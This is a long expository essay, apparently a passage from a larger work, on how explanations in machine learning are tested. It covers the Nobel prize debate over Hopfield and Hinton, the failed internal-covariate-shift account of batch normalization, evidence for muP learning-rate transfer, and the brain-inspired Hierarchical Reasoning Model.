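Supporters of the decision can point to an exchange between the two fields. Hopfield's network has the same form as a spin glass, a disordered magnet that physicists had studied for years, and physicists used this knowledge to work out when the network's memory succeeds or fails (Cambridge University Press, 2024). The physicist Leo van Hemmen told Physics Today that "the Hopfield model is excellent physics by itself". On this view, the prize rewarded a way of thinking about large systems of simple parts, whether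 or not those parts are atoms.

Ludlow, a philosopher, has no objection to a computer scientist winning the prize, but he thinks the Academy misled the public about why the work matters, since Boltzmann machines play almost no role in current AI. This criticism is fair to the announcement but less fair to the scientific background, where the Academy says that other methods later replaced Boltzmann-machine pretraining. Ludlow also argues that the machine added little to a long tradition of theories about association, in which ideas or neurons become linked by being active together. He says its one new feature is that it weakens connections between neurons that don't fire together, but the rule weakens connections between neurons that do fire together during the sleep phase. Comparing the two phases provides all the information about the other weights that is needed to adjust each weight, and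 no earlier theory in Ludlow's account does this.

Other critics think the Academy chose the wrong people. Fortune (2024) reported complaints that the Academy had overlooked Paul Werbos, who worked on backpropagation in the 1970s, and Shun-ichi Amari, who studied networks like Hopfield's a decade before Hopfield did. In *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, Schmidhuber accused the winners of republishing methods by Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko without citing them. The Academy's background paper cites both Amari and Werbos and says that Hinton and two colleagues "reinvented" backpropagation in 1986.

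The official citation is easiest to defend as historical credit, because the Boltzmann machine led to the pretraining that revived interest in deep networks. The claim about the foundation of today's machine learning is harder to defend. Backpropagation fits that description much better, but it owes little to statistical physics. Hinton helped show what backpropagation could do, but he was not the first to invent it.

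## Batch normalization and the explanation that failed

After 2012, researchers could train deep networks without pretraining, but they still had to choose the starting weights carefully and keep the learning rate low. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced a technique that made training much easier. They said it worked because it stopped each layer's inputs from drifting during training. The technique became standard in image-recognition networks. In 2018, however, an experiment showed that it works almost as well when the inputs drift a great deal.

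### Rescaling each neuron

A computer usually runs a small batch of examples through a network before each change to the weights. Batch normalization takes the weighted sum that a neuron has calculated for each example in the batch, and rescales these sums before they reach the activation function:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here x is the neuron's sum for one example, μ is the mean over the batch, σ² is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale where that works better.

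Suppose a batch has four images, and a neuron's sums for them are 5, 11, 11 and 13. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so the computer subtracts 10 and divides by 3, which gives −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the neuron passes on −2.33, 1.67, 1.67 and 3. Now suppose the earlier layers change and the sums become 110, 122, 122 and 126. The mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 6, so the normalized values are the same as before.

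After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance from the training data. Otherwise its output for one image would depend on the other images in the batch.

### Internal covariate shift

Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when a system's inputs change between training and use, as when a speech recogniser trained on adults is used by children. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the idea to single layers. Each layer's inputs come from the layers before it, so they change as those layers learn. They called this change *internal covariate shift* and argued that it slows training because the layer must keep adjusting. The shift can also push a neuron's sums into the flat parts of an older activation function, where the gradient almost vanishes.

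To check this, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and tracked the inputs to one typical neuron. With batch normalization the inputs were much steadier, and the network learned faster. They then added the technique to Inception, one of the best networks for recognising objects in photographs.

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
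|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Ioffe and Szegedy reported that batch normalization needed 14 times fewer steps, a figure that comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone reduced the steps by a factor of only 2.3. The larger figure is still a fair measure of what the technique made possible, because Inception could not use the higher learning rate without it. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried that, the weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

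These results were good evidence for the technique but much weaker evidence for the explanation. Batch normalization changes several things besides making inputs steadier. For example, Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that multiplying all of a neuron's weights by 10 leaves its normalized output unchanged but makes the gradient for those weights 10 times smaller. This keeps large weights from growing out of control, whether or not drifting inputs are a problem.

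Researchers could also have arrived at the technique without thinking about shift. They had known since the 1990s that networks learn faster if the input data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they could have tried the same thing on the hidden layers. Ioffe and Szegedy mention that Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio had used a similar layer in 2013 for a different purpose.

### Training with deliberate drift

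In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) separated batch normalization from its supposed mechanism. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and added random noise to each neuron's output just after batch normalization. They changed the mean and spread of the noise at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting.

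If batch normalization worked by keeping the inputs stable, adding noise should have removed most of its benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. It also trained much better than a network without batch normalization, even though its inputs were less stable. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization, it did not learn at all. So unstable inputs can be harmful, but batch normalization can evidently help without making them stable.

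A defender of the original explanation could say that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, and that what matters is how much a layer has to readjust. Santurkar and colleagues tested this too. They calculated the gradient for a layer, updated only the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again on the same examples:

shift = ‖gradient before − gradient after‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, taken over all the layer's weights. Suppose the gradient for one weight in the fifth layer is −0.4, so the computer increases the weight. If the gradient becomes +0.1 once the first four layers have changed, that increase was in the wrong direction. The shift for this weight is 0.5.

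By this measure, networks with batch normalization had as much shift as those without it, and often more. The difference was greatest in a 25-layer network with no activation functions. The two gradients were nearly identical throughout training without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized network learned far better.

Santurkar and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation in the formula with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value. The layers' inputs then shifted more than in a network with no normalization, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization.

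Suppose that someone in 2015 gave the shift explanation a probability of 0.5. The speed-up might have had a probability of 0.8 if the explanation was true and 0.5 if it was false, because normalizing the input data already helped. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so the speed-up raises the explanation's probability to about 0.62. Suppose also that the result of the noise experiment had a probability of 0.05 if the explanation was true and 0.5 if it was false. That result lowers the explanation's probability to about 0.14, though batch normalization remains just as useful.

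### Smoothness, learning rates and direction

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the *loss landscape* smoother. Each point in this landscape is a possible setting of the network's weights, and the height at that point is the network's error. The gradient gives the slope at the current position, which is a poor guide to a long step if the slope changes quickly.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is (b/2)w². The slope is bw, so b measures how quickly the slope changes. A step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηb)w. If b is 100, a learning rate of 0.01 takes w to its best value, 0, in one step, but a rate of 0.03 turns w into −2w, and the error grows with every step. If b is 10, any learning rate below 0.2 works.

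With batch normalization, the gradient in the CIFAR-10 network changed far less along the direction of each step, in some cases by a factor of nearly 100. The other normalizations had a similar effect. Santurkar and colleagues also proved that normalizing a layer's outputs limits how steeply the error can change with them. However, the bound guarantees an improvement only if γ is no larger than σ.

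In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that without batch normalization they had to reduce the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001. At 0.0001, the normalized network did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its results were between those it achieved at 0.0001 and 0.1. They concluded that most of the benefit of batch normalization is that it allows a higher learning rate.

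They also had an explanation for why higher rates become possible. In a deep network without normalization, a large step can make the numbers grow from layer to layer. If each of 110 layers made them 10 percent larger, they would end up about 36,000 times as large. Batch normalization rescales the numbers at each layer, so the growth cannot build up.

In *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) pointed out that batch normalization separates the length of a neuron's weights from their direction. The weights (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, so they give the same output after normalization. Training can therefore use the weights to find the direction and γ to set the length.

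Kohler and colleagues proved that this speeds up training in some simple cases, assuming that the inputs follow a bell curve and the step size adapts. The error then falls by a constant factor at each step instead of more and more slowly. An error that falls by 10 percent per step reaches a millionth of its starting value in about 130 steps, while one that falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, takes a million. They criticised the smoothness account because a smoother landscape could at best make the slower kind of error fall a few times faster. They also objected that Santurkar and colleagues' proof considers only one direction in the landscape and holds γ and β fixed, although networks learn both.

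### Were the later explanations post hoc?

All three of these explanations appeared three years after the technique, when everyone already knew batch normalization worked. They are therefore post hoc, but they are not post hoc rationalizations, because nobody presented them as the reason for inventing it. Judging by the 2015 paper, the shift explanation came first and led to the technique, but it failed. So the order in which the explanations appeared is a poor guide to which of them is right.

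A more useful test is to change the proposed cause while leaving the technique in place. Bjorck and colleagues did this by lowering the learning rate, and the benefit of batch normalization disappeared. They also confirmed two predictions of their account, in which batch normalization works by stopping runaway growth. The technique failed when the computer updated the mean and variance only every other batch, and shallower networks tolerated higher learning rates without normalization.

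But Ioffe and Szegedy's table suggests that the learning rate is only part of the explanation. Their second network had the same learning rate as the original Inception and still needed fewer than half as many steps. Bjorck and colleagues may have found what matters most in a very deep network but missed other factors that matter in other networks.

The smoothness account has had a less direct test. Santurkar and colleagues showed that several normalizations both smooth the landscape and speed up training, as their account predicts. They did not run the equivalent of their noise experiment, which would have been to make the landscape rougher while keeping batch normalization. The account of length and direction has the best proofs, but only for problems much simpler than recognising photographs. It gets some support from *weight normalization*, which separates length from direction without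 using batches and also speeds up training.

These accounts are also partly compatible. A smoother landscape and numbers that don't grow out of control would both allow larger steps, so evidence that larger steps matter doesn't favor either account.

### Transformers without normalization

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of network that usually relies on a relative of batch normalization. *Layer normalization* calculates the mean and variance over the neurons in a layer for one piece of the input at a time, not over a batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the inputs and outputs of such layers in trained networks and often found an S-shaped curve. The layers left ordinary values nearly in proportion but squashed extreme ones. They therefore replaced each layer with a function that has this shape:

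DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the network learns α, γ and β. If α is 0.5, tanh turns an input of 0.2 into about 0.10, but 50 and 100 both become 1.00. The function does not calculate a mean or a variance.

The new networks worked about as well as the old ones. In language models with 70 billion weights, both versions had the same prediction error and the same average score on 15 tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tested their explanation by removing tanh but keeping α, and training became unstable and failed. This is good evidence that squashing matters, at least in the image-recognition transformers where they tried it.

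The result makes it less likely that deep networks in general need something to hold the mean and variance of each layer's inputs fixed. But it is only weak evidence about batch normalization itself. In early experiments, the new function did not easily replace batch normalization in older image-recognition networks. Zhu and colleagues note that other researchers had already trained networks of that kind without normalization, by combining carefully chosen starting weights, constraints on the weights during training and limits on the size of the gradient.

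### The alchemy debate

Batch normalization had become the main example in a wider argument before anyone ran the noise experiment. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), this meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but were poorly understood. The post compares this with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis.

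Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and later one of Zhu's co-authors, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He wrote that Rahimi's complaint was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". LeCun also thought this attitude dangerous, because researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years partly for lack of mathematical guarantees.

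LeCun's history is a good defence of using batch normalization before anyone understands it, but Rahimi and Recht had not asked people to stop using it. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that they wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention", and that rigour mainly meant better experiments. Rahimi had also meant to say that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice", but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical approaches were important and asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that newcomers could learn from. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), another commentator thought that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi did not make, but that LeCun's points about the role of theory in engineering were good.

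The comparison with steam engines also leaves out that Ioffe and Szegedy, unusually, put their explanation in the full title of their paper. Watt's engine could succeed without any claim about the nature of heat. Carnot's theorem is a closer parallel, but Carnot needed his false premise about heat to derive it, whereas the formula for batch normalization works the same way whatever one believes about internal covariate shift. The noise experiment was much like what Rahimi had asked for, and Santurkar and colleagues thanked him and Recht for comments on a draft.

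### Speculation and explanation

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers often present speculation as explanation, and batch normalization was their first example. Ioffe and Szegedy had written that the technique reduces changes in the distribution of a layer's inputs, but they never specified how to measure these changes, which made the claim hard to test. Santurkar and colleagues had to choose their own measures, and a defender of the claim could still propose another. Lipton and Steinhardt also found a later paper that described the internal-covariate-shift problem as "well-known", although nobody had shown that it made networks hard to train.

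The explanation still circulates. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, presents batch normalization as a way to resolve internal covariate shift. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) calls the shift "a known issue for deep neural nets", but adds that there is no consensus on why the technique works. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original explanation seems to be invalid. It also calls the term "internal covariate shift" a misnomer, because ordinary covariate shift is a different problem.

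Even so, *Dive into Deep Learning* defends Ioffe and Szegedy, arguing that their idea deserves no more criticism than the thousands of equally vague claims published every year, and that critics probably chose it because it was so well known. One can also argue that an idea meant to suggest an experiment need not meet the standard for a tested claim. Internal covariate shift gave Ioffe and Szegedy a reason to try something that turned out to be very valuable. It also led others to new methods. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) accepted the shift as the problem to solve and proposed a technique that, unlike batch normalization, could train on one example at a time.

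Lipton and Steinhardt accept that speculation has this role, and ask only that authors label it. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. The paper speculates at length about a similarity between dropout and sexual reproduction, but only in a section called "Motivation", and few readers would have taken dropout's success as evidence about sexual reproduction.

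This defence covers much of what Ioffe and Szegedy wrote, including their cautious statement that batch normalization "takes a step towards" reducing the shift. It does not cover their later statement that they had "verified" that reducing the shift lets deep networks train with an older activation function. They had trained one such network with batch normalization and one without, and only the first learned. The experiment showed that batch normalization helped, but it could not show that the reduced shift was the reason.

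## Learning-rate transfer, a training rule derived from theory

Ioffe and Szegedy's idea about drifting inputs led them to batch normalization, but it gave no number to check. In 2020 Greg Yang and Edward Hu used a theory of very wide networks to work out how a network's settings should change as the network grows. Their result, the *maximal update parametrization* (muP), predicted that the best learning rate found on a small model could be used on a large one. Tests published in 2022 largely supported this prediction, and developers have since used versions of muP for many large language models. Later experiments suggest that the theory explains only part of this success.

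### Why the best learning rate moves

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Developers usually choose it by trying several values and keeping the best, but for the largest models even a few extra training runs cost too much.

They could try the values on a smaller model instead, but the best rate usually depends on the *width*, the number of neurons in each hidden layer. If the layer before a neuron becomes 32 times as wide, and training changes each weight by the same amount as before, the neuron's sum changes much more. So a rate that suits a narrow network can be far too high for a wide one. In one of the 2022 tests, on a small image-recognition network, the best rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

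### The limit of infinite width

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu studied what happens to training as a network's width grows without limit. The result depends on the rule for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. Under some rules, the numbers inside the network also grow without limit. Yang and Hu proved that under every usable rule in a broad family, the hidden neurons either keep almost the same responses they had at the random start or learn new ones, which is called feature learning. Under the rule called muP, every layer learns as much as it can without the numbers growing out of control.

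If training approaches a definite limit as networks get wider, and the learning rate still matters in that limit, then the best learning rate should also approach a definite value. Two wide enough networks should therefore have nearly the same best rate.

Yang, Hu and colleagues illustrate this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with a sum of n random numbers. If the numbers average zero and have a typical size of 1, a hundred of them typically add up to about 10 in size, and ten thousand to about 100. The constant c that scales the sum to about 3 is 0.3 for the hundred numbers and 0.03 for the ten thousand, but c√n is 3 both times. Someone who tunes c√n instead of c can therefore tune it once and reuse the answer for any n. In the same way, muP converts each setting so that the part left to tune, called the base rate, does not depend on width.

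The team wrote that they had "hypothesized and verified" the transfer of settings between widths. It is unclear from the published papers whether the hypothesis came before the first experiments, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) describes transfer as a by-product that Yang and Hu observed. But Yang and Hu had published the scaling for ordinary gradient descent in 2020, for a different purpose, so nobody had adjusted it to fit measurements of the best learning rate, which makes the result use-novel in Worrall's terms.

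### Why the rate falls as 1/n

Language models usually train with Adam, a method that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each step therefore moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. When the weights into a hidden neuron change, its sum changes by:

Δh = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ

Here the x's are the n inputs and the Δw's are the changes in their weights. The gradient for each weight contains that weight's input as a factor, so the changes tend to correlate with the inputs. The terms then mostly have the same sign and add up. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the total is about nη, so it stays the same at every width only if η is proportional to 1/n.

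At a width of 256, a rate of 0.001 changes the sum by about 0.26. At a width of 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 8.2, or 32 times as much. To keep the change the same, the rate must be 32 times lower, or about 0.00003. If the terms had random signs, the total would grow only as the square root of the width, and dividing the rate by 5.7 would be enough. The derivation therefore assumes that the updates line up with the inputs, which researchers call *alignment*.

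A language model's embedding layer, by contrast, is a table that gives each word or part of a word a list of n numbers. Looking up an entry does not involve a sum over n, so the layer's learning rate should stay the same as the network gets wider. Standard training uses one rate for the whole network, and a rate low enough for the hidden layers leaves the embeddings of a very wide network almost untrained. The team therefore expected a wide network using muP to beat a standard one, even if the standard network's single rate was perfectly tuned.

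### The 2022 tests

With muP, the best base learning rate for the image-recognition network was the same at widths of 128 and 8,192. The best rate was also stable in transformers trained with Adam. As the team had expected, the widest of these transformers did better than a standard one with a tuned rate. In another test, on transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, wider networks matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training.

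They also measured what happened inside a transformer during its first four training steps. With standard settings, the changes in its outputs grew with width, while the changes in its embeddings did not. With muP, neither set of changes grew with width. This is more direct evidence for the derivation than a good final result, at least for the start of training.

The team then tuned small models and copied the settings to larger ones.

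| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Result with copied settings | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million weights | Translation score 35.33 | 35.00 when tuned directly at the same cost |
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | Error (loss) 1.683 | 1.731 with existing settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | Error (loss) 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

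Training failed completely when the team copied settings to the translation model without muP, as it did for the smaller version of BERT and for BERT-large.

The GPT-3 result attracted the most interest, because the tuning took only 7 percent as much computation as training the large model once. Across a set of benchmarks, the model was comparable to the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. But this is the weakest of the three comparisons. The team discovered afterwards that their comparison model used a different method for keeping track of word positions. They had also trained the muP model with more precise arithmetic, because training kept failing without it, and lacked the resources to retrain the comparison model in the same way. The experiment showed that tuning a very small model could produce good settings for a large one, but not how much of the improvement came from muP.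 The translation test is better evidence of muP's contribution, because both methods had the same budget and the team repeated each search 25 times.

### The same rule from matrix norms

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives the same scaling with elementary linear algebra. Its condition is based on the *spectral norm* of a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a hidden layer with as many outputs as inputs, the weight matrix and each update must both have a spectral norm of about 1, whatever the width.

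In an update from one example, every row is a multiple of the same list of inputs. If all n × n entries have size η, the update's spectral norm is nη. Keeping this norm constant again requires η to fall as 1/n. *Extending μP* (2026) uses this approach to derive the rule for a version of Adam and several other training methods, and finds that the best learning rate transfers across widths in Llama 2 models.

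Yang worked on both derivations, and the second set out to explain muP more simply, so it was not an independent discovery. But it shows that the argument for the scaling rule does not need the infinite limit. The argument relies instead on the requirement that each layer's outputs, and the changes in them, stay the same size at every width. The 2022 derivation for Adam had already relied on such requirements and on rules of thumb about large sums. The full theory of infinite width for Adam came afterwards, in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023).

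Suppose that in 2022 a sceptic thought the learning rate was equally likely to need dividing by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 when a network's width increased from 256 to 8,192. If experiments then showed that 32 was right, as the theory implied, the likelihood ratio would be about 6 in the theory's favour. But someone who had never thought about infinite networks, and had just added up n small changes, would also have said 32, so the likelihood ratio between the theory and that person's view would be 1.

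Yang and Hu's results about infinite width are also theorems, so experiments could not make them more certain. The tests could support only the further claim that real networks are wide enough to train roughly as infinitely wide ones would. The theory still deserves credit for leading to the discovery, because the team wrote that their insights from the infinite limit had inspired them to look for transfer.

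### Other rules that also transfer

*Tensor Programs V* also argued that muP should be the only parametrization, or set of scaling rules, that lets settings transfer across widths. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this on tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights. They compared four parametrizations, giving each layer its own learning rate, and all four allowed transfer. The best results with Adam came from the standard starting weights, with a constant rate for the embedding layer and rates proportional to 1/n elsewhere.

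This is strong evidence against the claim that muP is unique, but the best-performing recipe still uses muP's rates for the embedding and hidden layers. It differs mainly in the output layer, where muP makes the starting weights smaller. Everett and colleagues also questioned the alignment assumption. Their measurements suggested it was often too conservative, and in many settings the best scaling was one the earlier theory would have ruled out.

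Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, separated the parts of muP more thoroughly by testing all 16 combinations of four differences between muP and a standard transformer. Nearly all of muP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Adding that one change to the standard network made it transfer about as well as muP, and removing it from muP made muP unstable.

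Their standard network already divided every learning rate by the width, so this ablation tested whether the embedding layer should be an exception, not whether the 1/n rule holds for hidden layers. *Tensor Programs V* had warned in 2022 that lowering every rate would leave the embeddings untrained. The result supports that part of its explanation and makes the other changes look mostly unnecessary.

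### Weight decay and the start of training

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the theory's account of large models. They trained Llama-type language models of different widths and measured alignment throughout. The theory's assumption held only at the start of training, when a small relative change in the weights affected a layer's outputs much more in a wide network than in a narrow one. This difference soon disappeared, so for most of the training the wide network did not need smaller relative changes.

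One reason is that the derivation considers a single example, but real training steps average over many. Each step in these experiments used about a million pieces of text, while the layers had at most a few thousand inputs. Contributions from the other text can then outweigh the part of the update that lines up with any one input.

Kosson and colleagues argue that *weight decay* makes transfer work after this point. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction ηλ, where λ is a setting that developers choose. After a while the shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). If a network becomes 16 times as wide, muP divides η by 16. With λ unchanged, the relative updates end up a quarter of the size they were in the narrow network, but multiplying λ by 16 keeps them the same size. Several groups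 had already found that learning rates transfer well only when λ is raised in this way, even though raising it cancels muP's adjustment later in training.

On this account, muP is useful because it makes the first updates smaller. Developers often do this with a *warm-up*, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. When Kosson and colleagues replaced muP's scaling with a stronger warm-up, the best learning rate still transferred well in some cases, though training was less stable at high rates. An ordinary warm-up was not enough, even when it lasted half of training.

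But the warm-ups that worked began by dividing the learning rate by the increase in width, which is muP's factor. So the 1/n rule still looks right for the beginning of training. The theory should also hold then, because it assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps. Real language models train for far more steps than this assumption allows, so the theory is much less likely to describe the rest of their training.

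Supporters of muP can reply that the theory never excluded weight decay. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives within the muP framework the rule that works, which is to keep ηλ constant as the width changes. But other groups had already found this rule by experiment, so the derivation is an accommodation, and it does not restore the alignment assumption. A better reply is that transfer can occur without weight decay. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports approximate transfer across widths without it, using a different training method for some of the weights. Kosson and colleagues had also seen partial transfer without weight decay. They attribute it to the weights' continued growth, which gradually makes the relative updates similar at every width.

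### Larger models and longer runs

Even if muP handles width correctly, developers building a larger model usually also add layers and train on more data, and the original theory covers neither. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that muP transferred the learning rate well to wider image-recognition models but not to a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate stayed stable across widths but fell in longer runs, and added a separate cube-root rule under which a run eight times as long needs half the learning rate.

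Another approach is to measure the best rate on several smaller models and extend the trend, without any theory of why it changes. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with models of 550 million to 3 billion weights and got:

η = 38.46 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

In this formula, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text, and ten times as much text lowers the best rate to about 45 percent of its former value. The team used the formula to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and both did better on English and Chinese knowledge tests than models that used an extended version of muP. They also found that separate learning rates for different parts of the network gave no real improvement, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result for the embedding layer.

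Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on muP at large scale. This is a fair conclusion about the whole recipe they tested, but the experiment is weak evidence about the 1/n rule. They made the 4-billion-weight model by widening a 2-billion-weight model, and doubling the number of weights this way requires only about 40 percent more width. The rule would hardly change the learning rate for so small an increase, so the poor result probably came from something else, such as the adjustment for longer training.

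Stable learning rates also don't guarantee good models. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared muP with a standard setup on models that predict people's actions, with about 10 million to 500 million weights. The best learning rate varied by a factor of 5 with the standard setup and 2 with muP, but the muP models had higher loss at every size.

### Why a small model is enough

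*Tensor Programs V* ended with what it called a theoretical puzzle. Tuning a small model is useful only if the model is wide enough to have nearly the same best learning rate as the large one, but not so wide that it performs nearly as well, because then there would be no reason to train the large model. The experiments showed that such widths exist, but the team could not explain why.

Hayou gave the first proof that, under muP, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the network gets wider. With standard settings, it shrinks towards zero instead. The proof covers networks of any depth, but only those without activation functions and with only the hidden layers trained. After one training step, the gap between the best rate and its limit shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the width, so it would be about 5.7 times smaller at a width of 8,192 than at 256.

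Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that the best learning rate has to approach its limit quickly. Suppose that making a model ten times as wide brings both its loss and its best learning rate ten times closer to their limits. Near the best rate, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so a ten times smaller error in the rate adds a hundred times less loss. The extra loss from using the small model's rate then shrinks much faster than the benefit of extra width. If the best rate came only about three times closer, the two would shrink equally fast, and tuning a small model would lose this advantage.

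Ghosh and colleagues also constructed an artificial task in which muP fails to help. The best learning rate seemed stable up to a width of 8,192, then shifted abruptly. muP alone therefore cannot explain useful transfer. They suggest that most of the improvement during training comes from a few patterns of change in the weights, which are nearly the same at every width and largely determine the best rate. Extra width then adds smaller improvements that hardly affect the best rate. They found this pattern in language models trained with Adam. With Muon, a newer training method, the improvement was spread over many more patterns, so the explanation may not apply to it.

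## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its claimed debt to the brain

Yang and Hu's theory gave a scaling rule that others could check by measuring learning rates. A theory can also inspire a design by analogy, without giving any number to check. In June 2025, researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and at Tsinghua University published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network based on how different parts of the brain work at different speeds. It beat some much larger language models on a well-known set of puzzles, and its designers attributed much of this success to the ideas they took from the brain. Other researchers then replaced the brain-inspired parts and found that some of them had little effect on performance.

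### A fast module and a slow one

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) list three features of the brain that inspired the design. Higher areas of the cortex handle more abstract information than lower ones. The levels also work at different speeds, reflected in slow theta waves (4–8 cycles per second) and fast gamma waves (30–100). The brain is also *recurrent*, meaning that signals travel in loops, so it can work on the same information repeatedly.

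HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with four layers. Each module keeps a state, a large set of numbers that it updates as it works. One pass has four steps:

1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. An output layer turns the slow module's state into an answer.

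An outer loop runs up to 16 passes, starting each new one from the states where the last one ended. During training, the computer checks the answer and adjusts the weights after every pass, a method called *deep supervision*. Wang and colleagues say the brain also inspired this method, citing evidence that brain rhythms control when learning happens.

The model has a halting rule. After each pass, it estimates the chance that its current answer is right and how well it would do by continuing, and it stops if the first estimate is higher. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way people switch between quick, automatic thinking and slow deliberation.

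### The fixed-point argument

A pass contains six updates, four fast and two slow. Backpropagation would normally go through all of them, so the computer would have to store every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues backpropagated through only the last update of each module, which saves memory. They also thought this more plausible in a brain, which is unlikely to keep a full record of its past states.

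Their justification assumes that the states have stopped changing. Suppose the state is a single number z, and each update replaces it with 0.2z + w, where w is a weight. After many updates z settles at 1.25w, because at that value another update changes nothing. This is called a *fixed point*. Raising w by 0.01 raises the fixed point by 0.0125. Someone who looked only at the last update, and treated the previous z as a constant, would calculate a rise of 0.01, which is close. In general:

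exact gradient = one-step gradient / (1 − J)

Here J is how much the new state changes per unit of change in the old one, and in the example it is 0.2. If J were 0.9, the one-step gradient would be only a tenth of the exact one. In HRM, J is a large matrix, so a poor approximation can also point in the wrong direction. The shortcut is sound if the states have reached a fixed point and J is small.

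### The scores and the mouse cortex

HRM has 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. The main test was ARC-AGI-1. Each of its tasks shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3 percent, though others often give the figure as 41. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 21.2 percent.

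An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 21 percent. Wang and colleagues attributed their model's improvement over it to the two-module hierarchical design and the halting rule. Because they changed both, the comparison could not show how much the hierarchical design contributed.

They also compared HRM with the brains of mice, using the *participation ratio*, a measure of how many independent ways a set of signals varies:

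PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 16/4, or 4. If one of the variances is 10 instead, the ratio is 169/103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation is now in a single direction.

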